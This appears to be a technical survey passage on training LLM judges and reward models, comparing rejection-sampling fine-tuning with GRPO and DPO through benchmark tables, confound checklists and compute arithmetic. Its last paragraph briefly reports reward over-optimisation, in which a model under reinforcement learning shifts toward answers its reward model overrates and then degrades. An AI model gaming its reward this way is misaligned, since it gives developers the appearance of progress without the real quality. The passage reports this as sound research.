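Xu, Zhou and colleagues at Salesforce trained a judge for reasoning problems. They sampled three models' answers to mathematics and reading-comprehension questions and paired right answers with wrong ones, which gave about 10,000 items. They started from CompassJudger-7B, a predecessor of CompassJudger-2 that was already trained as a judge.

The supervised baseline is a form of RFT with a teacher. Llama-3.1-70B wrote 20 traces per item, and the researchers kept one that reached the right verdict. If all 20 traces gave the same verdict, they fine-tuned on the item's label alone, so the baseline mixes trace and label-only training. The DPO baseline adds one rejected trace per item.

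The team also modified GRPO to reduce position bias. For each item, the judge writes 16 traces with the better answer first and 16 with it second. Each trace's advantage is the sum of two terms, one comparing the trace with all 32 and the other comparing it with the 16 in the same order.

The joint term matters most when the judge always picks the first answer. All 16 traces in one order are then right and all 16 in the other order are wrong. Rewards are equal within each order, so ordinary GRPO gives no training signal. The joint term compares all 32 traces, giving the right ones +1 and the wrong ones −1, which trains the judge away from choosing the first answer when it is the worse one. RFT would instead reinforce choosing the first answer on this item, since it would accept only traces that did so.

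In the table, accuracy is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the correct answer in both orders. Consistency is the share on which it picks the same answer in both orders.

| Training | JudgeBench accuracy | JudgeBench consistency | ReasoningJudgeBench accuracy | ReasoningJudgeBench consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (CompassJudger-7B) | 49.1 | 68.9 | 37.7 | 68.6 |
| RFT, teacher's traces | 42.9 | 62.9 | 33.0 | 57.1 |
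| DPO, teacher's traces | 46.6 | 68.3 | 38.8 | 69.7 |
| GRPO, balanced labels | 52.0 | 73.4 | 41.3 | 75.5 |
| GRPO, both orders as separate items, 16 traces each | 51.1 | 76.0 | 38.8 | 71.6 |
| GRPO, both orders as separate items, 32 traces each | 51.7 | 77.7 | 42.0 | 78.0 |
| GRPO, joint term only | 49.1 | 69.4 | 38.0 | 68.6 |
| GRPO, both terms | 56.9 | 81.1 | 45.0 | 80.5 |

RFT made the judge worse on every measure, while ordinary GRPO improved it. Ordinary GRPO scored 9.1 points higher than RFT on JudgeBench and 8.4 points higher on ReasoningJudgeBench. The modified GRPO beat RFT by 14.0 and 12.1 points. Ordinary GRPO's 2.9-point gain over the starting judge on JudgeBench could be chance, because the benchmark has only 350 pairs. Its 3.7-point gain on ReasoningJudgeBench, which has 1,483 pairs, is less likely to be chance.

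Xu, Zhou and colleagues say RFT fails because the teacher's traces are unlike anything the student would write, and because a student that imitates a teacher can hardly surpass it. The second reason is especially strong here because the teacher, Llama-3.1-70B, scores 38.8 on ReasoningJudgeBench, about one point more than the student before training. A judge that copies it can gain almost nothing and can lose skills it already has.

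The experiment therefore provides little evidence about RFT with the judge's own traces. Under the same strict rule, the company's later FARE-8B, trained mostly by iterated RFT on its own traces, beats the modified GRPO by about six points on ReasoningJudgeBench and is about level with it on JudgeBench. FARE-8B had a newer base model and far more data, so the comparison does not show that RFT is the better method, but it does show that RFT at that scale can produce a strong judge of reasoning.

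Training on reasoning with the modified GRPO lowered the judge's accuracy on HHH, a test about helpful and harmless answers, from 83.3 to 77.8.

### RFT on the judge's own traces

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) come closer to a clean test in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*. Their judge, TIR-Judge, can write Python code and read its output before it decides. They trained some versions with reinforcement learning and fine-tuned another only on its own accepted traces (RFT). They report modest gains from RFT and substantial gains from the first round of reinforcement learning, and conclude that online training is necessary.

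One of their examples shows the judge learning to check answers with code. A user asks for a letter in all capitals that uses the letter O at least 40 times. Before judge training, Qwen3-8B counts without code, finds 23 in answer A and 20 in answer B, then writes that B has more and chooses B. The trained judge writes a short program that finds 58 in A and 60 in B and shows that B is not entirely in capitals, so the judge chooses A.

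Giving the untrained Qwen3 models access to Python raised their scores by less than a point or lowered them. This may explain why RFT gained so little. The filter can only choose among traces the model already writes, so a model that rarely uses code well supplies few good examples to train on. GRPO starts with the same shortage, but as the model improves, the next samples come from the improved model.

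A trace earns a reward of 1 if the verdict is right, the format is correct and the code runs without errors. It earns only 0.1 if the verdict is right but one of the other conditions fails, and nothing if the verdict is wrong. On safety and general helpfulness questions, the format rule also requires the judge to decide without code, so that it doesn't run programs needlessly.

Another comparison comes from *StepWiser* (2025), a Meta paper about a judge that assesses a solution chunk by chunk as a model writes it. The best judge needed both written reasoning and reinforcement learning. In the RFT run, the training loss flattened out quickly. This is consistent with the idea that a model soon stops learning from a single batch of its own successes, but it is weak evidence by itself. A model assigns high probability to its own text from the start, so the loss has little room to fall. The verdict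 is also a tiny part of each trace, so accuracy could improve without a visible change in the loss.

### A near tie on scarce data

*JURIST* has no RFT version, but it compares GRPO with ordinary supervised training. Qin and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter judge to pick a working program from several attempts at a coding problem, using labels from unit tests. Most of their training problems are older and easier than the test problems. Their method uses a small set of newer problems, with answers from stronger models, to learn how much weight to give each older item.

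| Training | All test problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9 | 62.0 |
| SFT on the right choice, 442 pairs from stronger models | 82.1 | 65.9 |
| GRPO on the small set | 82.1 | 66.7 |
| GRPO on the older problems | 83.4 | 69.0 |
| GRPO on the older problems, learned weights | 84.7 | 71.6 |

The SFT judge and the GRPO judge in the second and third rows trained on closely related data, and their scores are nearly the same. GRPO did better only with the larger set of older problems. Reinforcement learning may need many training items before it improves on SFT, but the test is too small to be confident of this. Of its 131 problems, every attempt works on 83 and none works on 17, so the judge's choice matters on only 31. The 1.3-point gap between SFT and GRPO with the older problems amounts to fewer than two test problems.

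### RFT as a first stage

Many developers use RFT as a first stage before reinforcement learning rather than as a replacement for it. This stage teaches the judge a readable format and a way of comparing answers. When the judge is then sampled several times per item, more items get a mix of right and wrong verdicts, and GRPO can learn only from those items.

*Think-J* measured what each stage adds for Llama-3-8B. Its first stage resembles RFT with a teacher because it uses R1's traces for a small set of items checked for accuracy. The table gives RewardBench scores when the second stage uses HelpSteer2.

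| First stage | No second stage | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8 | 79.1 | 80.8 |
| R1's full traces | – | 81.4 | 78.7 |
| R1's explanations only | 76.5 | 83.2 | 84.1 |

GRPO alone gained 12.0 points and the first stage alone gained 7.7. Together they gained 15.3, less than the sum of 19.7, so GRPO alone can produce some of the improvement that comes from the 707 examples. Without the first stage, GRPO still scored six points above the RFT baseline.

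A poor first stage can make the final result worse. When the first stage used R1's full traces, GRPO ended up 2.1 points lower than with no first stage. Huang and colleagues think most judgments depend on one deciding factor and that long reasoning makes the traces harder to improve. This may be true of general preferences but not of mathematics, where a judge often has to check many steps.

Xu, Chen and colleagues tested whether the first stage needs a teacher. For one version of their judge, Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote traces with code, the team kept about 10,000 with right verdicts, and the student trained on those before reinforcement learning. The other version, TIR-Judge-Zero, had no teacher and repeated a cycle:

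1. Train the judge with reinforcement learning.
2. Sample four traces per item from the result.
3. Keep one trace that has the right verdict, the right format and working code, preferring short traces with few runs of code.
4. Fine-tune the original model on the kept traces, then return to step 1 with this model.

RFT takes up steps 2 to 4 and consolidates what reinforcement learning has found, as in Tencent's pipeline for its vision-language model. It also reduces the compute needed to run the judge, because the selection favours short traces.

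Averaged over six benchmarks of pairwise judging, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 76.4 when trained without a teacher and 75.2 when trained with one, up from 62.2 for the untrained model with access to Python. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 76.5 and 76.7, up from 67.1. A teacher therefore seems unnecessary, although the comparison slightly favours the models trained without one, because they went through reinforcement learning up to three times and the others only once.

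Other judges were trained in the same order. RM-R1 learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces before GRPO, and DeepSeek-GRM, like Libra-RM, went through RFT before reinforcement learning. Every GRPO run in *JURIST* also starts from a supervised warm-up. In such a pipeline, comparing the finished judge with the judge after the first stage shows what the more compute-intensive second stage added. The difference in hardware can be large. In *Beyond Correctness* (2026), which trains biomedical judges from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, supervised training used one A100 GPU, while GRPO used eight of the faster H100s.

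### Scores of well-known judges trained with reinforcement learning

J1, RM-R1 and DeepSeek-GRM, all from 2025, are frequent points of comparison in newer papers. J1 came from researchers who had also worked on *Self-Taught Evaluators*, and it learned from verdict rewards without a teacher's traces. Xu, Chen and colleagues list these scores, some of which they took from the original papers:

| Judge | Training items | PPE Correctness | RewardBench | JudgeBench |
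|---|---|---|---|---|
| J1-8B | 22,000 | 59.2 | 85.7 | 42.0 |
| J1-70B | 22,000 | 72.8 | 93.3 | 60.0 |
| RM-R1-Instruct-7B | 73,000 | 62.9 | 85.2 | 60.3 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Distill-7B | 73,000 | 66.9 | 80.1 | 67.7 |
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B | 237,000 | 59.8 | 86.1 | – |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | – | 65.5 | 87.0 | 67.5 |
| TIR-Judge-Zero 8B | 26,000 | 75.7 | 89.1 | 72.0 |

J1-70B scores 93.3 on RewardBench, five points above the 88.3 that *Self-Taught Evaluators* reached with RFT at the same size, also using constructed labels. A better starting model accounts for part of that gap, since a version of the RFT judge built on the newer Llama 3.1 scores 90.0 in the comparison by Huang and colleagues. The effect of the starting model is even clearer with Qwen3-8B, which, without further training, beats both J1-8B and DeepSeek-GRM-27B on every benchmark for which they have scores.

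The choice of first stage also affects how the two small RM-R1 judges perform. The judge built on a model that had already learned reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 does better than the other on the two reasoning benchmarks but worse on RewardBench, which includes ordinary chat.

Scoring rules differ as well. RM-R1-DeepSeek-Distill-7B scores 67.7 on JudgeBench in this table but 16.3 in *J4R*, which counts a judgment as correct only if the judge is right in both response orders. The model also often failed to follow the output format there. J1-8B's 42.0 is lower than random guessing would score on single verdicts, so it was probably scored under the stricter rule too.

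### RFT and reinforcement learning side by side

The last table includes only studies that report scores for both methods from the same starting model, and its differences are calculated from unrounded scores. In every row, the RFT judge learned from at least some traces that its own model had not written, while the judges trained online sampled all of theirs. GRPO's lead therefore combines the effects of learning from rejected traces, using fresh samples and having a different source of traces. *Think-J* and *J4R* suggest that the rejected traces account for a large part of the lead, since DPO alone closed 41% to 90% of the gap to ordinary GRPO.

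| Study and test | Starting model | RFT | RL | Difference | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, HelpSteer2 data, RewardBench, GRPO | Llama-3-8B | 74.8 | 84.1 | +9.3 | A critic that knew the label wrote some of the RFT traces |
| Same, GRPO | Qwen2.5-7B | 79.8 | 85.3 | +5.5 | Same, and the paper also prints the RFT scores as PPO's |
| Same, PPO | Llama-3-8B | 74.8 | 73.2 | −1.6 | Critic's traces; PPO training may have been unstable |
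| Same, HH-RLHF data | Llama-3-8B | 72.2 | 81.1 | +8.9 | Critic's traces; RL score is the better of DPO and online training |
| Same, HH-RLHF data | Qwen2.5-7B | 79.7 | 82.0 | +2.3 | Critic's traces; RL score is the better of DPO and online training |
| Xu, Zhou and colleagues, JudgeBench, ordinary GRPO | CompassJudger-7B | 42.9 | 52.0 | +9.1 | A teacher hardly better than the student wrote the RFT traces; some items were label-only |
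| Same, modified GRPO | CompassJudger-7B | 42.9 | 56.9 | +14.0 | Same, and only GRPO compared the two orders |
| Same, ReasoningJudgeBench, ordinary GRPO | CompassJudger-7B | 33.0 | 41.3 | +8.4 | Same teacher and label-only items |
| Same, modified GRPO | CompassJudger-7B | 33.0 | 45.0 | +12.1 | Same, and only GRPO compared the two orders |

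## Why it serves as the baseline, and what makes a comparison fair

When a new training method produces a better judge, the improvement could come from the labels or from how the method learns from them. Comparing the new judge with the untrained model does not separate these two causes. Comparing it with an RFT judge helps, because RFT trains the same model on the same items and labels and changes only how the model learns. For example, when Mahan and colleagues trained judges on UltraInteract, DPO gained about 21 points over the untrained judge and RFT gained 11 from the same labels, so RFT alone was enough for about half of DPO's gain.

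RFT is also easy to run, so there is little reason to use a more complicated method that cannot beat it. Because RFT on fresh samples starts out in the same direction as reinforcement learning, a lead over a well-run RFT baseline likely comes from using failed traces or fresher samples, or from weighting easy and hard items differently.

The baseline often appears under another name. Mahan and colleagues call it STaR-SFT, and Xu, Zhou and colleagues call their version distillation-based SFT because a teacher wrote the traces. A table row labelled "SFT with CoT" (chain of thought, meaning written reasoning) can also be the same procedure, but a reader has to check which model wrote the traces and whether the researchers dropped those with the wrong verdict. If they kept every trace, the judge also learned the sampler's mistakes, and the row is not an RFT baseline.

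### What has to match

| Should match | How a mismatch can create a false gain for the new method |
|---|---|
| Sampler | RFT imitates a weak or unfamiliar teacher, while the new method learns from the judge's own traces |
| Prompts | The new method skips uninformative items or shows each pair in both orders, and RFT does neither |
| Number of samples | The new method draws more traces and so finds right verdicts on hard items that RFT misses |
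| Rounds | RFT learns from the starting model's traces, while the new method samples from an improving judge |
| Selection rule | RFT keeps every accepted trace, so easy items fill its training data |
| Tuning effort | The researchers try many settings for the new method and one for RFT |
| Starting model | The new method starts from a stronger model |
| Votes at test time | The new judge votes over many judgments, and the RFT judge gives one |

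Most of these mismatches can also favour RFT, for instance if its traces come from an excellent teacher. The selection rule takes the least compute to get right, since trying a cap on traces per item requires another fine-tuning run but no new samples.

The starting model can affect a judge's score as much as a training method does. Xu, Zhou and colleagues applied their modified GRPO to two models with 7 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average score on three reasoning benchmarks rose from 35.9 to 46.0, and CompassJudger-7B's rose from 43.6 to 50.4. The weaker model gained more but still ended 4.4 points lower. An untrained judge's score also depends on the prompt. When the team replaced CompassJudger's prompt with their own, the 7-billion-parameter version gained 3.1 points on JudgeBench, while the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions lost 4.0 and 4.6. The untrained and trained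 judges should therefore use the same prompt.

Tuning can raise a score by luck as well as by finding better settings. If nine settings are equally good and chance moves their scores with a standard deviation of one point, the best of the nine will score about 1.5 points above the average. Researchers should therefore choose settings on separate validation data and tune the baseline separately. The choice of settings can also change accuracy by several points. Xu, Zhou and colleagues tried four group sizes for their modified GRPO, and its accuracy on ReasoningJudgeBench ranged from 40.7% with 24 traces per item to 45.0% with 32, the size they used for their final judge.

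A search can also expose mistakes in the baseline. During tuning, Chaudhry found that the RFT code did not train the model to write the token that ends an answer. On validation problems, up to 36% of answers ran into the length limit. Chaudhry fixed the code and restarted every run. Without the fix, GRPO's lead would have looked larger than it was.

Votes at test time can add as much as training does. The final judge in *J4R* scored 56.9% on JudgeBench with one judgment in each answer order, 62.0% with a vote of four and 64.9% with a vote of 30. Equal numbers of votes are not always a fair match either, because some judges write much longer traces. The cost of a judgment is roughly

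$$2 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens written}$$

operations. RM-R1-32B writes 1,792 tokens on average, compared with 270 for the 7-billion-parameter judge, so one of its judgments costs about as much as 30 from the smaller model. A comparison at equal cost therefore sets RM-R1's 54.3% against 64.9%.

### A comparison that matches most of the list

*C2* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2026) matches more of these conditions than most studies do. Its method trains one model to write a checklist of yes/no questions about a pair of answers, and a second model to judge the pair. The judge first classifies the checklist as helpful or misleading. If the checklist is classified as misleading, the judge evaluates the pair again without it.

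Preference pairs come with no checklists, so the researchers sample 16 for each pair and measure how each one affects an untrained judge. For a pair $c$ with label $l$, opposite verdict $\bar{l}$ and checklist $r$, the margin is

$$m(r) = \log p(l \mid c, r) - \log p(\bar{l} \mid c, r)$$

A checklist counts as helpful if $m(r) > \max(0, m_\varnothing)$, where $m_\varnothing$ is the margin with no checklist. If the judge gives the right verdict a probability of 0.4 without a checklist, one that raises it to 0.45 does not count, because the judge would still be wrong. If the probability starts at 0.7, the checklist has to raise it further. The researchers keep the most helpful and the most misleading checklist for each pair, train the writer on them with DPO, and train the judge with GRPO.

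They compare the result with a judge trained by GRPO without checklists:

- **Data and starting model.** Both judges start from the same model and the same 5,000 pairs.
- **Training length.** Checklists turn each pair into as many as three training items, so the plain judge makes three passes over its data and the C2 judge makes one. This gives 15,000 items for the plain judge and 14,296 or 14,806 for C2, depending on the model.
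- **Tuning.** The researchers tried three reward weightings for the plain judge and four for C2, and chose between them on 500 held-out pairs.
- **Votes.** A C2 judgment uses about 2.3 times as many tokens as a plain one, so the plain judge gets 2.5 votes for each of C2's. C2 still leads by two to three points on RewardBench.

The match is incomplete because C2 also samples checklists before training and trains a checklist writer, and the plain judge's budget includes nothing to offset either.

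C2 also lacks a judge trained with RFT. The nearest equivalent is a version without misleading checklists, where the writer is trained by SFT on only the helpful ones. Averaged over three benchmarks, this version scores 3.6 points below the full method when both start from Tulu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model, and 2.8 points below it when both start from Qwen3-8B. But the judge's training data also excludes the misleading checklists in this version, so the drop can't be attributed to the switch from DPO to SFT alone.

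### One sampling budget, worked through

Suppose a trainer has 10,000 labelled pairs. RFT samples eight judgments per pair once, for a total of 80,000. Reinforcement learning makes three passes over the pairs and samples eight new judgments per pair each time, for a total of 240,000. If reinforcement learning performs better, the extra 160,000 judgments could be the reason.

The trainer can equalise the number of judgments by drawing 24 per pair at once for RFT, or by running three rounds of RFT with eight per pair, each round sampling from the latest judge. The table assumes that 70% of judgments match the label and that RFT keeps all of these and trains on each once. Training on a judgment takes about three times as many operations as generating it, so the table counts compute as one unit for each judgment sampled and three for each one used in training. The last column gives the chance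 of at least one right verdict on a hard pair whose pass rate stays at 0.05.

| Plan | Sampled | Used in training | Cost | Right verdict on a hard pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFT, 8 per pair, once | 80,000 | 56,000 | 248,000 | 34% |
| RFT, 24 per pair, once | 240,000 | 168,000 | 744,000 | 71% |
| RFT, three rounds of 8 | 240,000 | 168,000 | 744,000 | 71% |
| Reinforcement learning, three passes of 8 | 240,000 | 240,000 | 960,000 | 71% |

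If reinforcement learning beats RFT with eight samples but not with 24, its lead came from the number of samples. If it beats RFT with 24 samples but not three-round RFT, its lead came from fresher samples. Three-round RFT refreshes its samples only three times, while online training refreshes them at nearly every step, so a small remaining lead could also be due to freshness.

Neither fix makes total compute equal, because reinforcement learning also trains on failed judgments. The gap grows if RFT keeps only one trace per pair. The plan with 24 samples then uses at most 270,000 units of compute, less than a third of what reinforcement learning uses. GPU time can differ again, because generating text one token at a time uses the hardware less efficiently than training does. A paper should therefore state which budget it held equal.

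Drawing more samples per pair can also make the baseline worse if some labels are wrong. When the trainer keeps one trace per pair, more mislabeled pairs enter the training set because more of them have at least one trace that agrees with the wrong label. The trainer can check for this by running RFT with both the smaller and the larger number of samples.

### Controls that answer other questions

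RFT tests whether a new method adds anything to the simplest use of judgment traces. Other baselines test other explanations for a high score.

| Control | Explanation it rules out if the new method clearly beats it |
|---|---|
| Untrained judge, same prompt and votes | The starting model was already this good |
| Label-only fine-tuning | The labels account for the gain, and training on reasoning adds nothing |
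| Scalar reward model on the same pairs | A cheaper kind of reward model would do as well |
| DPO on the same samples | The rejected traces account for the gain, and online sampling adds nothing |
| Iterated RFT | Fresher right verdicts account for the gain, and rejected traces add nothing |
| Reinforcement learning with a reward for format only | The judge only learned to finish and state a readable verdict |
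| Reinforcement learning with a random reward | The training procedure raises scores whatever the labels are |

The DPO and iterated RFT controls are most useful together. Single-round RFT uses neither rejected traces nor fresh samples. DPO adds the rejected traces, iterated RFT adds fresher samples, and online reinforcement learning has both. Comparing all four shows which addition matters and whether each still helps once the other is present. Huang and colleagues ran three of the four in *Think-J*.

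A fair comparison controls for format separately, because benchmarks usually count an unreadable verdict as wrong. For example, an untrained judge that fails to state a verdict on 10% of pairs and is right on 70% of the rest scores 63%. If training only taught it to state a verdict on every pair, at the same accuracy, it would score 70% without judging any better.

Training with a random reward tests whether the training procedure improves accuracy by itself. In Chaudhry's counting task, a random reward lowered greedy accuracy from 67.3% to 47.7%, so GRPO's gains there did depend on rewarding correct answers. This was a single run on a task that involved no judging, and a judge could respond differently.

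Label-only fine-tuning is the most important control for a judge paper to include. On ContractNLI it beat RFT by almost ten points on verdicts, so a new method could beat RFT there and still be worse than the simplest classifier.

### How published comparisons measure up

The next table applies the list to five studies. The last column names the run that would have helped most to explain the result.

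| Study and method tested | Matched | Not matched | Missing run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahan and colleagues, DPO | Starting model, labels, own traces, three rounds, learning rate, 32 votes | DPO skips items on which all verdicts agree | RFT on only the items that DPO used |
| Yu and colleagues, DPO | Model size, roughly the number of examples | Starting checkpoint, difficulty of items, sampler, learning rate | SFT on the accepted traces from the DPO stage |
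| Huang and colleagues, GRPO | Starting model, preference pairs, 707 first-stage examples | Number and freshness of samples; a critic that knew the label wrote some RFT traces | RFT on the judge's own traces |
| Xu, Zhou and colleagues, GRPO | Starting model, pairs, scoring in both orders | Sampler and freshness of samples: a teacher wrote the RFT traces in advance, while GRPO sampled from the judge as it trained | RFT on the judge's own traces |
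| Kawabata and Sugawara, C2 against plain GRPO | Starting model, pairs, training length, tuning, votes | Sampling and training of checklists | Any judge trained with RFT |

Mahan and colleagues come closest to a fair test of RFT, although an equal learning rate is not the same as equal tuning.

Both GRPO studies with an RFT baseline have the most damaging mismatch, which is in the sampler. Fixing it would have taken little extra work, because both teams already had to sample traces from their own judge for GRPO. They could have filtered a first batch of those traces and fine-tuned on it.

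### RFT as a test of a finished reward model

All of these studies measure judges by their accuracy on labelled answers. Some reward models with high accuracy work poorly as rewards for training, so researchers also test a reward model by what another model learns from it. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) lists two common ways to do this: best-of-N selection, and RFT on the outputs the reward model prefers.

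This use of RFT trains a language model on answers selected by a separate, already finished reward model, whose weights stay fixed. A row labelled "rejection sampling" in such an experiment therefore does not measure how well a judge trained with RFT would perform.

Kawabata and Sugawara ran this test with Qwen3-8B. They sampled eight answers to each of 20,000 prompts that they had not used to train the judges, and had each judge pick the best one. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the picks. In a second experiment, they used the judges to build preference pairs and trained with DPO instead. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often GPT-4o picks a model's answer over a reference model's, and its length-controlled score corrects for a bias towards long answers. Arena-Hard is a similar test with harder prompts.

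| Training of Qwen3-8B | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4 | 39.2 | 70.1 |
| RFT, plain GRPO judge selects | 39.3 | 39.9 | 70.4 |
| RFT, C2 selects | 41.3 | 42.1 | 72.6 |
| DPO, plain GRPO judge selects | 38.2 | 41.2 | 71.8 |
| DPO, C2 selects | 40.9 | 44.0 | 74.6 |

C2 leads by 2.0 to 2.2 points with RFT and by 2.7 or 2.8 with DPO. The difference is probably real because the tests agree, but each row is a single result with no measure of variation between training runs. The experiment also has no model fine-tuned on randomly chosen answers, so it is unclear whether the plain judge's choices helped at all, or whether Qwen3-8B gained its 1.9 length-controlled points from training on its own outputs.

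Fine-tuning also keeps only part of the gain from selection. When C2 picked the best of eight answers at test time, Qwen3-8B scored 75.9 on Arena-Hard, compared with 73.2 when the plain judge picked. When the model answered once without a judge, it scored 72.6 after RFT with C2 and 70.4 after RFT with the plain judge. RFT kept a little under half of the gain with C2 and about a tenth with the plain judge.

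The DPO experiments show that a judge's accuracy can be only loosely connected to its usefulness for training. With Qwen3-8B, C2 beat the plain judge by 3.8 points in average accuracy on four benchmarks and by 6.5 points on RM-Bench. The model trained with C2 scored 2.7 points higher on length-controlled AlpacaEval than the one trained with the plain judge. With Tulu 3, C2's accuracy leads were smaller, at 3.3 points on average and 0.7 on RM-Bench, but the AlpacaEval gain was 6.0 points. Kawabata and Sugawara suggest that Qwen3's answers to the same prompt are more alike than Tulu 3's, so even a good judge has less to choose between.

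Yan and colleagues used RFT to check whether scores on their benchmark, VerifyBench, matter in practice. The benchmark has 2,000 answers to reasoning questions, half of them right, and a verifier must decide whether each answer agrees with a reference answer. For the experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct wrote 64 solutions to each training question in GSM8K and MATH. Four language models and a rule-based program, math-verify, each filtered the solutions, and the team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on each filtered set for one pass.

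The strongest verifier, gpt-oss-20b, scores 94.8% on VerifyBench, and the weakest of the four language models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, scores 73.1%. After the same number of training steps, the model trained on gpt-oss-20b's selection did better on all three mathematics tests. When verifiers of different quality were used as the reward for GRPO, a weak verifier could leave the model worse than before training.

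A verifier's overall score can be misleading for a particular task. Math-verify scores only 67.0% on VerifyBench because it handles multiple-choice and text answers badly. But it scores 85.6% on numerical answers, the kind that GSM8K uses, compared with 72.2% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

The test also separates verifiers less well when the sampler is strong. Suppose one verifier judges 73% of solutions correctly and another 95%, and each is as accurate on right solutions as on wrong ones. If 90% of the sampled solutions are right, wrong ones make up 3.9% of what the first verifier accepts and 0.6% of what the second accepts. If only half are right, the shares are 27% and 5%.

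RFT also exposes a reward model's weaknesses less than reinforcement learning does. In RFT, the reward model only ranks a handful of answers from a model that has not yet adapted to it. In reinforcement learning, the model keeps changing to get more reward, including by moving towards answers that the reward model overrates. In the case from *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, where the trained model improved and then got much worse, a single round of RFT could easily have stopped before the decline.
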